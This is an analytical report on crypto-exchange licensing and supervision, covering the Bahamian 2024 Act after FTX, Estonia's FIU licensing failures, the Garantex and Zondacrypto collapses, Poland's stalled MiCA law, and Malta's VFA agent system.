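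But these companies were small and new to the group. FTX had owned its Japanese exchange for well under a year and LedgerX for about a year. They had inherited their managers and controls from earlier owners. Perhaps Bankman-Fried left them alone because there was much more to take elsewhere, in which case strict rules only diverted him to an easier target. That would still have helped customers in Japan, but not those of the main exchange. The comparison covers only three companies with customers, and none of them faced a long and determined attempt at theft.

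The Cypriot customers had a claim to cash held separately, but they could not get it quickly. Their firm depended on its parent's systems and staff, and had to wait for a bankruptcy court and a change of owner. The Japanese subsidiary needed more than three months to rebuild its withdrawal system. Supervisors who want customers to be able to withdraw their money in a crisis have to check that a local company can operate without the rest of its group.

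The scope of a license mattered more than the reputation of the country that issued it. Operating in a strict country was not enough to protect FTX's main US exchange, which held money-transmission licenses from individual states and went into bankruptcy with the rest of the group. LedgerX, which had the same parent and also operated in the US, survived. Of the two companies, the CFTC could examine only LedgerX.

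### What the 2024 Act changed

In 2023, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas published a draft replacement for the 2020 Act, written by the law firm Hogan Lovells, and cited lessons from the crypto crash. The commission said it had begun consolidating a review of the Act in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. The new law came into force on July 29, 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*.

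The *Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, 2024*, published by the Securities Commission of The Bahamas, is a much stricter law. It covers anyone who offers crypto services from or through a place in the country, even if the company was incorporated elsewhere. FTX Trading, which was run from Nassau, would have had to register.

A registered firm must now hold the minimum liquid capital that the commission sets and report its calculation every month. If its capital falls below 120% of the minimum, it must notify the commission within one business day. An approved auditor must check its accounts each year, and the firm must file them within four months. An exchange must also keep enough liquid assets in The Bahamas to cover a year of operating costs. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* describes these financial and custody requirements as the current standard for Bahamian exchanges.

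Bahamian rules now specify how firms must meet the once vague duty to protect customers' assets. A firm that stores coins must keep customers' coins at separate addresses on the public ledger and ensure that its own creditors cannot claim them. It must hold enough of each type of coin to cover what it owes. An independent auditor must review the firm's controls for meeting these requirements every year, and customers must receive a statement of their holdings every three months. Some exchanges elsewhere offer a "proof of reserves", which publicly demonstrates that they control certain coins, but the Bahamian rules go further by also covering debts and legal ownership.

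These rules would have made Alameda's borrowing plainly illegal unless customers had agreed to it. The law bars firms from lending or pledging customers' coins without their prior consent and a clear warning that they could lose everything. It also requires firms to avoid or manage conflicts of interest with connected parties, and registered firms need the commission's approval to act as market makers.

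Several gaps remain. The detailed custody rules cover digital assets, but FTX's scheme began with dollars in bank accounts. Customers' money is still protected mostly by the general duty to have "effective arrangements", unless the commission writes its own rules. Customers may also consent to lending with a click, as they do with most terms of service.

It is still unclear whether the Act would cover a firm like Alameda. Market making is not among the 16 activities the Act lists, although one of them, buying and selling crypto under contracts with third parties, might be broad enough to include it. If it isn't, a trading firm with the same owner as an exchange could again work from Nassau without registering. The commission could question such a firm, because it can summon anyone who may hold relevant information. But the capital, audit and segregation requirements apply to the registered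 company, and they don't require its owner to produce one set of audited accounts for everything he controls.

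## Estonia's thousand-plus crypto licenses

Estonia asked applicants for much less than The Bahamas did and licensed more than 1,300 crypto firms in just over two years. It assigned licensing to its Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), the public body that receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other businesses. The licenses covered only anti-money-laundering requirements.

### What the FIU could check

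Estonia regulated crypto early. Its anti-money-laundering law had covered "alternative means of payment" since 2008, and in 2016 the Supreme Court confirmed that this included trading in Bitcoin. A new act in November 2017 introduced two licenses, one for exchanging crypto for ordinary money and one for storing crypto. The same act loosened other rules. Until 2020 a firm did not have to identify an occasional customer who traded less than €15,000, according to the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit's *A Survey of Service Providers of Virtual Currency* (2020).

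In practice, the FIU could refuse an applicant only if someone connected with the company had a criminal conviction. It could not refuse a firm for having no office, staff or customers in Estonia, or for having a director with a string of bankruptcies. Among firms without convictions, sound and unsound ones therefore passed at about the same rate, so the license fails Edelman's test.

Four firms received licenses in the last weeks of 2017. By the end of 2019 the FIU had issued 2,447 licenses to 1,308 firms, most of which took both kinds of license. Many companies later admitted to officials that they had applied in Estonia only because a license there was cheap and easy to get. The country's e-residency program also made applying convenient, since it gives foreigners a digital identity they can use to run an Estonian company from abroad. By 2021, 44% of licensed firms had a current or former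 e-resident among their owners, directors or other associates.

The FIU described many "exit scams", in which a licensed firm blocked withdrawals and kept its customers' assets. The victims lived as far apart as Bulgaria and the Marshall Islands, and the owners were typically from Eastern Europe, so police had few people to question in Estonia.

### Directors and addresses for hire

Most foreign applicants used company-formation agents, which set up and administer companies for clients. The agents prepared the application and supplied an address and, if necessary, a director. According to the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) report *The Risks Related to Virtual Asset Service Providers in Estonia* (2022), agents also marketed the license abroad as a quality label that let a firm assure customers their property was in a safe place, but the FIU had not checked whether the property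 was safe.

Agents also sold companies that already had a license. Even a strict entry check would not have prevented this, because the buyer got a license that the FIU had granted after examining the seller. The Estonian Ministry of Finance's *Additional risk analysis of the riskiest sector of the National Risk Assessment*, written in 2021, described a similar trick in which agents and law firms filed proper paperwork with suitable directors, who resigned after the FIU granted the license. A random person with no access to the company's data then took over.

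Some of these directors could not tell FIU interviewers who owned their company or how it made money. Each firm also had to name a contact person to deal with the FIU on money laundering. The same person often filled this role for many firms and had to ask someone else whenever an inspector wanted information.

Fintech in Baltic's *Estonia Tightens Authorization of Virtual Asset Services* (2023) published the FIU's account of the applications it received after a later change in the law. Several companies had submitted identical business plans, and some documents were poor machine translations. Some of the people listed as directors or contact persons did not know they had been appointed.

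Interviews were the best way to expose false credentials. Three companies obtained licenses with the help of a board member whose CV listed anti-money-laundering jobs at large banks. When the FIU interviewed this person in 2021, it found that they knew little about the subject and had never worked at those banks. The FIU withdrew all three licenses and reported a crime.

### The 2021 survey

In the summer of 2021 the FIU sent a compulsory questionnaire to all 603 firms that then held a license, including those that had suspended business. It received 513 replies, and the other 90 firms ignored both the order and a reminder. Of the firms that replied, 173 had not started trading and 87 had handled less than €2,000 in the past year, which left 253 active firms to analyze. The FIU combined their answers with tax, police and company records, and published the results in January 2022.

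By an unofficial count that the FIU cited, about 55% of the world's crypto service providers were registered in Estonia in mid-2021, but their share of crypto trading was far smaller. None of the world's 30 largest exchanges had an Estonian license. The 253 active firms handled €20.3 billion between July 2020 and July 2021, while Binance alone traded $7.7 trillion in 2021, roughly 300 times as much. Fifteen firms handled more than 85% of the Estonian total.

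Few of the firms had much to do with Estonia. About two-thirds of license holders had first registered at one of four addresses in Tallinn, 226 of them in the same building. (The FIU also gives the share as five-sixths, but its counts for the four addresses add up to 426 firms, which fits two-thirds.) As a hub strategy, licensing brought Estonia very little. The 15 largest firms together had 27 employees in Estonia and paid about €1 million in Estonian taxes over 21 months, and two of them paid none.

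About 0.6% of the largest firms' customers were Estonian. This share is slightly too low, because the firms did not know or did not report where half of their customers lived. Among customers whose residence they reported, about 1.3% were Estonian. If the firms did not know where a million customers lived, that was also a serious failing, because their licenses depended on customer checks.

By early October 2021, only 62 crypto firms had reported a suspicious transaction that year, so about three-quarters of the active firms had reported none. A firm with a dozen customers might have nothing to report, but four of the 15 largest firms, each with a turnover of at least €100 million, had also filed no reports by mid-November. The FIU did not believe that firms of that size had seen no suspicious customers or transactions.

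Other countries sent Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit about 100 requests concerning Estonian crypto firms in the first ten months of 2021, up from 16 in 2019. Most were about the proceeds of fraud.

### Why the first tightening failed

By then Estonia had changed the law once. From March 2020, a crypto firm needed its registered office, management board and place of business in Estonia. Its owners and managers had to have a good business reputation, and it had to identify every customer. Existing firms had until July 1 to comply. Between March and July the FIU revoked 1,296 licenses held by 705 firms.

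In September 2020 the FIU called the results rapid and significant, though it doubted that the firms would become much more careful. In January 2022 it concluded that the amendments had not achieved their purpose.

Agents could supply a local presence as easily as they had supplied the applications, so any firm, sound or unsound, could rent a desk and a director in Tallinn. Sharing an address among 226 companies costs almost nothing, and one person can be the contact for dozens. Under the law, a board was in Estonia if it made its important decisions there, but officials had only the company's own documents and explanations as evidence.

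The mass revocation also removed the wrong firms. Most of the companies that lost their licenses in 2020 had never started business or had failed to update their paperwork in time. Only eight of that year's revocations resulted from a supervisory inspection, so a dishonest firm whose agent filed its paperwork on time would have kept its license.

The FIU also had far too few inspectors for the number of licenses. It made 34 on-site inspections in 2019, and 1,234 firms held licenses at the end of that year. At that rate, it would have needed about 36 years to visit them all. It made 13 on-site inspections in 2020 and 14 in 2021, along with hundreds of remote ones. Remote inspections can show that a firm doesn't answer letters, but they are a poor way to find out whether anyone works at its address.

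New applications took up much of the staff's time. The finance ministry counted 633 in 2020, plus 601 requests to change existing licenses. The FIU had 60 days to decide each case, or 120 with an extension, and could not check whether every applicant's internal rules matched the service it offered. More money would not have solved this quickly, because the ministry did not expect to find enough competent officials to hire. Refusing more applicants would have led to more lawsuits.

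The ministry wrote that the state was "guaranteeing" the reliability of licensed companies while having "no actual opportunity to prevent or mitigate the risks involved".

Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) became an independent agency in January 2021, with a much bigger budget. It had essentially finished recruiting only at the end of 2023 (Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit, 2024), and by then just 54 crypto firms were left to supervise. Estonia would have done better to hire the inspectors first and let their number limit how many licenses it granted.

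### Garantex

In November 2020, eight months after the stricter law took effect, the FIU licensed Garantex Europe, an exchange with many Russian customers. Garantex handled more than €5 billion a year, equal to about a quarter of the turnover of all 253 firms in the survey.

Matis Mäeker became director of Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) in June 2021 and decided to inspect the riskiest firms first. His staff began an on-site inspection of Garantex that December. The FIU reported in *Garantex Europe OÜ lost right to provide virtual currency services* (2022) that the company had not properly verified the identities of more than 90% of its customers. Some customers it had presented as private individuals were businesses moving tens of millions of euros for their own customers. Money linked to crime had passed through the exchange, and Garantex had systematically failed to report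 suspicious transactions.

Garantex gave up its license in February 2022, before the FIU could revoke it, but kept operating in secret. In 2024 an Estonian court convicted board members of helping it do so.

Estonia's case suggests that the FIU's small inspection team could have done more with better information. The team made 14 on-site inspections in 2021, almost enough to visit each of the 15 firms that handled most of the money. But crypto firms did not have to report their turnover regularly until late 2023, so the FIU had to send questionnaires to hundreds of small and dormant firms to find the large ones.

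### The 2022 law

Estonia's second attempt took effect on March 15, 2022. It raised capital requirements sharply, required internal audits and secure IT systems, and set higher standards for managers and contact persons. Every existing firm had to show that it met the new rules. Each company needs its own capital, even if an agent gives 200 of them the same address, and a contact person who has to pass an interview can't easily represent dozens of firms.

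Most firms did not apply for renewal. The law firm Sorainen reported that only 135 had done so by the June 2022 deadline. By May 2023, firms had given up nearly 200 licenses, and the FIU had revoked almost as many. It had issued only four new ones under the law.

Estonia cracked down partly out of fear for its reputation. It was still recovering from a scandal in which Russian money had flowed through the Tallinn branch of Danske Bank. Bloomberg Law's *Estonia Passes Key Money-Laundering Test After Crypto Crackdown* reported that officials had feared being put on the "grey list" of MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe committee that evaluates countries' defenses against money laundering. A bad evaluation would have hurt Estonian banks and businesses that had nothing to do with crypto. Foreign customers had been losing money to Estonian license holders for years, but the government acted most forcefully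 when the rest of the economy was at risk.

### How many licenses were there?

Published license counts differ by hundreds, sometimes for the same date. Later figures come from the Estonian Ministry of Finance's *The Estonian national risk assessment report in the field of money laundering* (2025) and MONEYVAL's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2025).

| Date | License holders | Source |
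|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 603 | Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit |
| End of 2019 | 1,234 | Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit |
| August 2020 | 353 | Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit |
| End of 2020 | 473 or 383 | Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit; Estonian Ministry of Finance |
| March 10, 2021 | 444 | Estonian Ministry of Finance |
| Summer 2021 | 603 or nearly 650 | Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit; Fintech in Baltic |
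| End of 2021 | 381 | Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit |
| May 2, 2022 | 369 | MONEYVAL |
| End of 2022 | 148 | Estonian Ministry of Finance |
| May 1, 2023 | 100 | Fintech in Baltic |
| End of 2023 | 54 | Estonian Ministry of Finance |
| End of 2024 | 42 | Estonian Ministry of Finance |
| May 2025 | 39 | MONEYVAL |

Some of the confusion comes from mixing counts of licenses with counts of firms. At the end of 2019, 1,234 firms held 2,314 licenses, which is why the FIU could revoke 1,808 licenses in 2020, more licenses than there were firms.

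Suspended firms probably explain most of the rest. The survey went to every firm with a valid license, including those that had suspended business, while the FIU's September 2021 count of about 400 left those firms out. The same difference may explain why the FIU's 2023 figures imply a starting total of 489 licenses (389 ended since March 2022 and 100 remaining), when it had counted 381 at the end of 2021. CoinDesk's *Estonia’s Registered Crypto Firms Drop 80%* used the larger total. No source explains why the FIU's and the ministry's counts differed by 90 firms at the end of 2020.

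### The case for the firms

The FIU opened its 2022 study by saying that many of the risks it described did not apply to most providers. It said most had good ties to Estonia, understandable business plans, experienced teams and adequate controls, and that some were innovative and brought income to the state.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, in which the FIU concluded that most firms' customer checks were seriously inadequate. About five-sixths of license holders had only one Estonian person or company among their owners, directors and other associates. The reassurance is more convincing as a claim about crime alone. Half of the firms that answered the survey did almost no business, so they cannot have laundered much money, and customers whose identities were poorly checked are not necessarily criminals.

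The crypto firms told Council of Europe assessors in 2022 that their high-risk rating was a matter of perception and that the authorities needed to understand the industry better. Most Estonian banks disagreed and avoided them as customers. However, the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (2022) received 1,865 reports from the firms in 2021, up from 530 the year before.

The mass departures after 2022 are also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than they look, since a small honest firm may have left because it couldn't afford the large capital requirements and yearly audits. The forged CVs and unwitting directors are much better evidence, but the FIU did not publish how many applications contained them.

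### Fewer firms, more money

The ministry's 2025 assessment rated the risk that remained after controls as medium, an improvement on 2021, when officials rated the sector's risk as high. Two-thirds of licensed firms filed suspicious-transaction reports in 2024, up from a tenth in 2020. More than half of inquiries from abroad now concerned firms that had already lost their licenses.

The 42 firms left at the end of 2024 handled about €32 billion that year, more than the 253 active firms had handled in the year to July 2021. The newer figure may count some transactions twice, because it adds up different services. Much of this money came from online casinos that accept crypto. Customers in Curaçao, where many such casinos are based, accounted for 54% of the volume of wallet services, and one Estonian firm handled 76% of that volume. The law did not require a crypto firm to identify the gamblers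 behind a casino's account. Cutting the number of licenses made supervision manageable, but a failure at a single firm could now affect most of the sector.

Some of the problem moved to Lithuania, which had 8 licensed crypto firms in 2020 and 850 by the end of 2022. Many companies that had lost their Estonian licenses applied there, and several Estonian agents advertised help with Lithuanian applications on their websites.

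Customers' assets remained poorly protected. In November 2019, officials drafting crypto rules noted that customers lacked the legal guarantees of regulated financial services. The 2022 capital requirement was a first step, but in 2023 a firm with an Estonian license went bankrupt owing its customers more than €200 million. That year hackers also stole more than €150 million in attacks on the crypto services Atomic Wallet and CoinsPaid.

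Estonia moved crypto licensing from its Financial Intelligence Unit to its financial supervisor at the start of 2025, partly to protect customers' assets better. The supervisor had issued no licenses under MiCA by the time of MONEYVAL's September 2025 report. The 39 remaining firms could continue under their old licenses until mid-2026. Zondacrypto, an exchange with an Estonian license, failed in 2026.

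## Zondacrypto, a licensed exchange that failed in 2026

Estonia's FIU licensed Zondacrypto's operating company, BB Trade Estonia OÜ, on October 5, 2020, seven months after the country's first stricter crypto law took effect. The company kept its license through the 2022 law, which drove most firms out. At the end of 2025 it was one of the 36 remaining license holders, according to the FIU's *Tagasiside virtuaalvääringu teenuse pakkujatele 2025* (Rahapesu Andmebüroo, 2026). About three months later, customers could not withdraw their money.

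Most of those customers were Polish. Sylwester Suszek founded the exchange in 2014 as BitBay, and it grew into one of the largest in Central and Eastern Europe, according to Notes from Poland (2026), an English-language news site.

### The founder and the wallet

A new owner bought the business in 2021, and Przemysław Kral took over as chief executive. Suszek disappeared after a business meeting in March 2022, and his fate is still unknown.

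Four years later, when customers were already complaining about blocked withdrawals, Kral said Suszek had promised to hand over the private key to a wallet of about 4,500 bitcoins but had vanished before doing so. A private key is the secret number needed to move coins out of a wallet. The bitcoins were worth about €290 million in April 2026. Kral published the wallet's address, but anyone can do that without controlling the wallet.

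This story has some problems. The auditor of the 2021 accounts had heard instead that management had restricted access to a bitcoin wallet for security reasons. An administrator later appointed by an Estonian court dated the loss of access to late 2022, about nine months after Suszek disappeared. The wallet also can't explain the whole shortfall, because at April's price it would have covered only about two-thirds of what the company turned out to owe.

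### Four sets of accounts

Estonian companies file their accounts in a public register. Ojczyk (2026), in *Zondacrypto*, reviewed BB Trade's filings for Business Insider Polska with two specialists, an anonymous restructuring adviser and the lawyer Robert Nogacki. Nogacki's firm seeks clients among the exchange's customers, so his conclusions need some caution, but the auditors' opinions are on the public record.

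An auditor gives a clean opinion when satisfied with a company's accounts, and a qualified opinion when they are acceptable apart from a stated problem. Anton Mullo of the firm Crowe DNW disclaimed an opinion on BB Trade's 2021 accounts, which means he could not gather enough evidence to judge them at all. BB Trade reported €482.8 million of crypto, and Mullo could not establish that it had recorded the coins correctly or who owned them.

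A new auditor, Sergei Tšistjakov, qualified the 2022 accounts because he could not confirm €155 million of crypto. He qualified the 2023 accounts for the same reason, this time with €172 million unconfirmed. Management offered him a notary's certificate in place of real evidence for that audit, and he refused it.

At market prices, 4,500 bitcoins were worth about €172 million at the end of 2023, so Tšistjakov was probably asking about the wallet whose key Kral later said was missing. But the same coins were worth only about €70 million at the end of 2022. If the accounts used market prices, there was more than one wallet he could not confirm that year.

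Tšistjakov gave the 2024 accounts a clean opinion, though it is unclear what had resolved the auditor's earlier doubts. Kral cited that opinion in April 2026 as proof that the finances were sound. But a clean opinion means only that the accounts describe the company fairly, and these accounts were alarming. Loans owed to BB Trade had grown from €12.3 million to €93.6 million in a year, and the largest, about €75 million in crypto, had no collateral. According to one note, the company had invested customers' funds for both short and long terms, although it promised in its terms of service not to invest or lend them. 73% of its operating revenue came from ZND, a token that the exchange issued itself, as FTX had issued FTT.

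Kral replied that people were confusing investment with market making, which keeps trading smooth. Lending coins to market makers is fairly common in crypto. That could explain the purpose of the big loan, but not why it had no collateral or how it could be consistent with the promise in the terms of service.

Customers were already leaving Zondacrypto in 2025. In *379 mln euro wyparowało z Zondy w rok*, Wysota (2026) found from the owner's documents that the amount the exchange owed customers fell from €722 million to €343 million that year. Lower coin prices may explain part of the drop, but an expert she consulted called it capital flight.

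### From the freeze to the bankruptcy

In early April 2026, Polish media reported that the exchange's visible bitcoin reserves had fallen sharply. Withdrawal requests surged, and many customers received nothing. The company insisted it was solvent. All three members of its supervisory board, who were supposed to oversee Kral's management, resigned within two weeks. They said they had asked about the availability of customers' assets and found "material inconsistencies".

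On May 18, the FIU partially suspended the license, barring BB Trade from accepting new customers or more money from existing ones, and ordered it to meet the license conditions by a deadline. Estonian law requires the FIU to set such a deadline before it revokes a license, but the FIU issued this order about six weeks after the first reports. (The Bahamian commission suspended FTX's registration two days after withdrawals stopped.) BB Trade never responded, and the FIU revoked the license on June 29, a day before it would have expired.

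A young woman in Vienna, rather than any authority, asked for the bankruptcy because the exchange owed her crypto and about €10,500 in cash. On August 27 a court in Tallinn declared BB Trade bankrupt, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zondacrypto była winna dłużnikom ponad 400 mln euro* (2026), which summarized other Polish outlets' reporting on the court documents. The court-appointed administrator had found debts of at least €431.9 million and assets of about €167,000, or 4 cents for every €100 owed. The court treated the 4,500 bitcoins as the company's only other significant property, but BB Trade could not access them.

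The administrator's report also suggested that the company may have been permanently insolvent since late 2022, an estimate tied to the date when BB Trade supposedly lost the wallet. If the estimate is right, the exchange took deposits for more than three years after it could no longer repay everyone. During that time it trained Polish police officers, tax officials and prosecutors in crypto, and in October 2025 it signed an 18.5 million zloty (about €4.3 million) sponsorship deal with the Polish Olympic Committee.

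Margus Lentsius, the bankruptcy trustee, has said claims could exceed €700 million. Few customers had come forward by mid-October, when claims stood at €30–40 million with less than two weeks left to file, according to Euronews' *Zondacrypto-Skandal* (2026).

### The criminal case

The bankruptcy court found that BB Trade could not pay its debts, but it did not decide whether anyone had committed a crime. Prosecutors in Katowice opened an investigation into suspected fraud and money laundering on April 17, and then estimated customers' losses at 350 million zloty (about €83 million) or more. The authorities detained five people between August 27 and September 5, according to Kancelaria Prawna Skarbiec's *Zonda (Zondacrypto)* (2026), a running account by Nogacki's law firm. One was the president of the Polish Olympic Committee, who faces charges.

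Kral's position is less clear. In July, Interia Biznes' *Tajne spotkanie w Zatoce Perskiej. Szef Zondacrypto miał otrzymać ofertę* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that prosecutors had begun talks with him about cooperating. He has denied misappropriating customers' money. Arrests in the investigation continued into late November, when a Warsaw court ordered a former agent of Poland's anti-corruption bureau held for three months, according to Cedar News' *Afera Zondacrypto* (2026). The case has led to charges but no verdict.

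Politicians have gone much further than the prosecutors. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in April that the exchange owed its success to money from the Russian mafia and to Russia's security services. Another minister said money from the platform's owners had funded groups close to the right-wing opposition, and one of those groups denied any wrongdoing. Both men were attacking their opponents over a crypto bill at the time, and no court has tested their claims.

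### What the license covered

The Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit supervised crypto firms under the anti-money-laundering act and mainly assessed whether their documents met the legal requirements. When it revoked Zondacrypto's license, it explained that it had no mandate to assess "the safekeeping and protection of clients' assets, their physical existence, or liquidity" (*The Financial Intelligence Unit revokes the operating licence*, 2026).

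That list covers nearly everything that went wrong at Zondacrypto. Somebody had lost a key, auditors could not confirm that the company controlled the coins, and the exchange ran out of assets to pay withdrawals. The license had been valid for almost six years, but nobody had made the checks that would let a customer treat it as a sign that the money was safe.

The statement fairly describes anti-money-laundering supervision, but Estonian law did give the FIU some financial information. The same act required license holders to have their annual accounts audited, as the lawyer Kristi Meidla noted in *Päring*, an inquiry to the FIU (Meidla, 2023). From 2022 they also needed a minimum amount of their own funds, and an auditor had to check this and send the FIU an opinion. The first report for existing firms was due by January 1, 2023.

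This check did not work well, as Mullo, the auditor who had disclaimed BB Trade's 2021 accounts, pointed out to the FIU a few days after FTX went bankrupt. In *RahaPTS päring, kiire. Omavahendite kontroll. Selgitus* (Mullo, 2022), an email exchange that named no client, he described a company with €500 million in crypto, €100 million in cash, €600 million owed to customers and €1 million of equity. The FIU's guidance excluded customers' assets from own funds and also said that debts to customers must not affect the result. Mullo could read this in two ways:

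- Subtract the crypto and ignore the debt: 1 − 500 = −€499 million.
- Subtract the crypto and add back the debt: 1 − 500 + 600 = €101 million.

The company's real cushion was €1 million, a figure that neither reading produces. The FIU ruled out the second reading. Mullo replied that none of his clients who kept customers' coins on their balance sheets would then pass, but that they could fix this by recording the coins off the balance sheet. A capital test does not protect customers if a firm can pass it by moving an entry in its books.

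In 2022 Mullo, an auditor, also asked the FIU how to tell whether coins belonged to the customers or to the company. The FIU answered that companies had to keep them separate so that they could show auditors who owned what. But in 2026 the FIU said that checking the safekeeping of customers' assets was outside its mandate, which left nobody with the job of enforcing the rule.

The FIU could still have done more with the powers it had. If an auditor cannot say who owns €483 million of crypto, that is a money-laundering concern as well as a financial one, because the coins might belong to anyone. The FIU could reasonably have asked BB Trade for a signed message from each wallet, which takes minutes and shows who holds the key. It is unclear whether it asked for anything like this, or what the company's own-funds reports contained.

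### Public warnings with no responsible supervisor

Several warning signs were public long before April 2026, and for each of them some authority had at least a partial right to act.

| Warning sign | Who could have acted | Why it led nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| The founder disappeared in March 2022 | Polish prosecutors | They investigated a suspected kidnapping, and opened a case on customers' losses only in April 2026 |
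| Auditors could not confirm the crypto in the accounts for 2021, 2022 and 2023 | The FIU, which could ask whether the company still met its license conditions | The FIU mainly checked documents and had no mandate to verify assets |
| The 2024 accounts disclosed an unsecured loan and the investment of customers' funds | Polish prosecutors, if the company had deceived customers in Poland | They took up the matter only after a press report on April 6, 2026 |
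| The exchange advertised eight times as many customers as its Estonian company served | The FIU, which could demand an explanation from the license holder | The FIU noticed, but did not know where the other customers belonged |

The last of these appears in *request for public information* (Mets, 2026), an email that the FIU's head of communication, Õnne Mets, sent to a Polish journalist on January 2, 2026. She wrote that the FIU had compared the Estonian company's reports with its website and found that the company served an "insignificant" number of the exchange's customers. The FIU had "no overview" of where else the exchange operated or under which license. The gap in customer numbers may be harmless, since exchanges tend to count everyone who ever opened an account. But the FIU could have asked BB Trade to name every company that served customers and say how many each one had. The Bahamian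 authorities failed to settle the same point with FTX.

Mets sent a blind copy to an address at Estonia's financial supervisor. The supervisor could examine customers' assets, but only at firms that held a MiCA license or were applying for one. It had the right powers, but for the 18 months after it took over crypto licensing, a different agency supervised Estonia's existing exchanges.

Ojczyk argues that the scandal might have been smaller if Polish investigators had read the accounts carefully. This is probably true, though easier to see in hindsight. Customers could have read the accounts too, but they would have had to find them in a foreign register and understand notes written in Estonian.

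### Polish customers and an Estonian license

In Poland the exchange had no supervisor. MiCA applies throughout the EU, but each country has to name the authority that enforces it, and Poland needed a law to do so. President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of the opposition, has vetoed the government's legislation three times. At the second veto, in February 2026, he argued that the measures were too onerous. Parliament failed to override the third veto on September 4, as Kancelaria Prawna Skarbiec noted. The Polish Financial Supervision Authority (KNF) said in September that it had never had the legal power to supervise crypto exchanges and still did not.

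Meanwhile, Estonian license holders could keep serving customers across the EU until July 1, 2026, as the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit (2025) had told an inquirer. As a result, neither the Estonian nor the Polish supervisor checked the Polish customers' assets, and the Polish one was unable to carry out any checks at all.

In April the government blamed the first two vetoes for this. Sławomir Mentzen, a leader of the far-right Confederation party, replied that the exchange was registered in Estonia, outside the reach of Polish regulators, and that the bills would have taken effect only in June 2026. He is right about the timing. If BB Trade lost its wallet in 2022, no bill from late 2025 could have recovered the coins. Tusk's government could also have proposed a law earlier.

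The vetoes mattered more for where the exchange sought its next license. Kral said in August 2025 that it could not apply for a MiCA license in Poland because the country had no MiCA law, so it was applying in Estonia and Cyprus. A Polish law might not have saved existing customers, but it would have removed his best reason for seeking a license abroad, away from the prosecutors who had been investigating Suszek's disappearance since 2022.

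### The Cypriot application

The exchange set up a new company in Cyprus in 2025 to hold the license. In early spring 2026 Kral flew to Nicosia with a team of ten to present the business to the Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission. Someone familiar with the trip told Rzeczpospolita that the meeting was meant to be a formality and that they "almost succeeded" (*Zondacrypto była o włos od przetrwania*, 2026).

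According to the newspaper, KNF chairman Jacek Jastrzębski intervened personally. He passed on allegations from prosecutors and Poland's internal security agency that criminal groups had invested in the exchange and laundered money through it on a large scale. The Cypriot regulator then refused the license. Parts of this account rely on unnamed sources, but the KNF confirmed that it had acted, and Kral had complained in April that somebody had phoned Cyprus to ask for a refusal.

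The newspaper adds that the Cypriot regulator had no grounds of its own to refuse. The applicant was a newly formed company, and an examiner who looked only at that company would have found little wrong with it. Three years of auditors' warnings about the exchange's operating company were in another EU country's public register. The material that stopped the application concerned money laundering, and none of the reporting suggests that anyone in Nicosia had discovered the missing assets.

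Polish officials also believed that large investors had promised to give Kral at least 100 million zloty (about €23 million) once he got the license. That was roughly 5% of the debts the administrator later counted. If Cyprus had approved the license, the exchange could have used that money to pay withdrawals for a while and kept collecting deposits in every EU country.

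## Malta and the European license passport

One approval in Cyprus would have let Zondacrypto serve customers throughout the EU. Several much larger exchanges got that kind of approval in Malta, a country of about 570,000 people whose government has tried to attract crypto firms since 2018.

### Malta's paid gatekeepers

In July 2018 Malta's parliament passed three laws to support the government's plan for a "Blockchain Island". (A blockchain is a shared ledger, like the one that records Bitcoin transactions.) Under the Virtual Financial Assets Act, the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), which already supervised banks and investment firms, would also supervise crypto exchanges and companies that offered new tokens to the public. The other two laws set up a scheme for certifying technology.

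Maltese licenses covered much more than Estonian ones of the same period. An exchange needed €730,000 of capital and had to safeguard its customers' assets, so the Malta Financial Services Authority had prudential powers that Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit lacked.

The Act also offered a way to handle the kind of examiner shortage that overwhelmed Estonia. To apply for a license, a company had to hire a "VFA agent", usually a law, accounting or advisory firm registered with the MFSA. The agent judged whether its client was fit and proper, then prepared and submitted the application. The MFSA made the final decision.

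Having private agents vet applicants is attractive for a small country because private firms can hire specialists faster than a public authority can, and the applicant pays for their time. An agent that vouched for a crook could also lose its registration, whereas Estonia's company-formation agents had no duty to vet anyone.

But the applicant chose and paid the agent, much as websites paid TRUSTe for a seal. An agent that turned a client away lost the fee, and the client could try another agent.

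How much an agent's screening helps depends on whether the authority still makes its own checks. As an invented example, suppose that an agent accepts half of the unsound firms that approach it, and that an authority checking independently would approve 40% of unsound applicants. Together they let through 20% of unsound firms. If the authority instead relies on the agent's file, it will tend to miss the same problems, and the share could rise to 40%, as if there were no agent. If an unsound firm can try three agents, its chance of being accepted by at least one rises from 50% to 87.5%, and even an independent authority then lets through 35%. This suggests that an authority using paid gatekeepers needs to know which clients they reject.

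MiCA has no such agents, and it has now replaced the Maltese Act. In late June 2026, days before the transitional period ended, the MFSA wrote to the boards of firms that still held the old licenses. The letter, *VFA Licence and Transition to CASP under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Act* (2026), referred them to ESMA's call for companies without a MiCA license to wind down in an orderly way.

### Binance, the "Malta-based" exchange

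In March 2018, before Malta's parliament had passed the crypto laws, Binance announced that it would move to Malta, and the prime minister, Joseph Muscat, publicly welcomed it. Journalists later called Binance a "Malta-based" exchange, and many people assumed that Malta regulated it, according to Cryptonary's *Binance not authorised by the Maltese financial watchdog* (2020).

Binance had no Maltese license, as the MFSA said in its *Public Statement* (2020) on February 21, 2020. The statement came almost two years after the announcement, in response to yet another article that used the phrase. The MFSA added that it was still assessing whether Binance had any activities in Malta that might fall outside its oversight. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, replied that the exchange was "not headquartered or operated in Malta" and that this had always been the case, according to The Block's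 *Binance is ‘not authorised’ to operate in Malta* (2020).

The misunderstanding persisted after the correction. In 2021, after warnings from regulators in other countries and a rise in complaints about unlicensed firms, the MFSA repeated that it did not oversee Binance (Malta Business Weekly's *MFSA warning to the public regarding Binance*).

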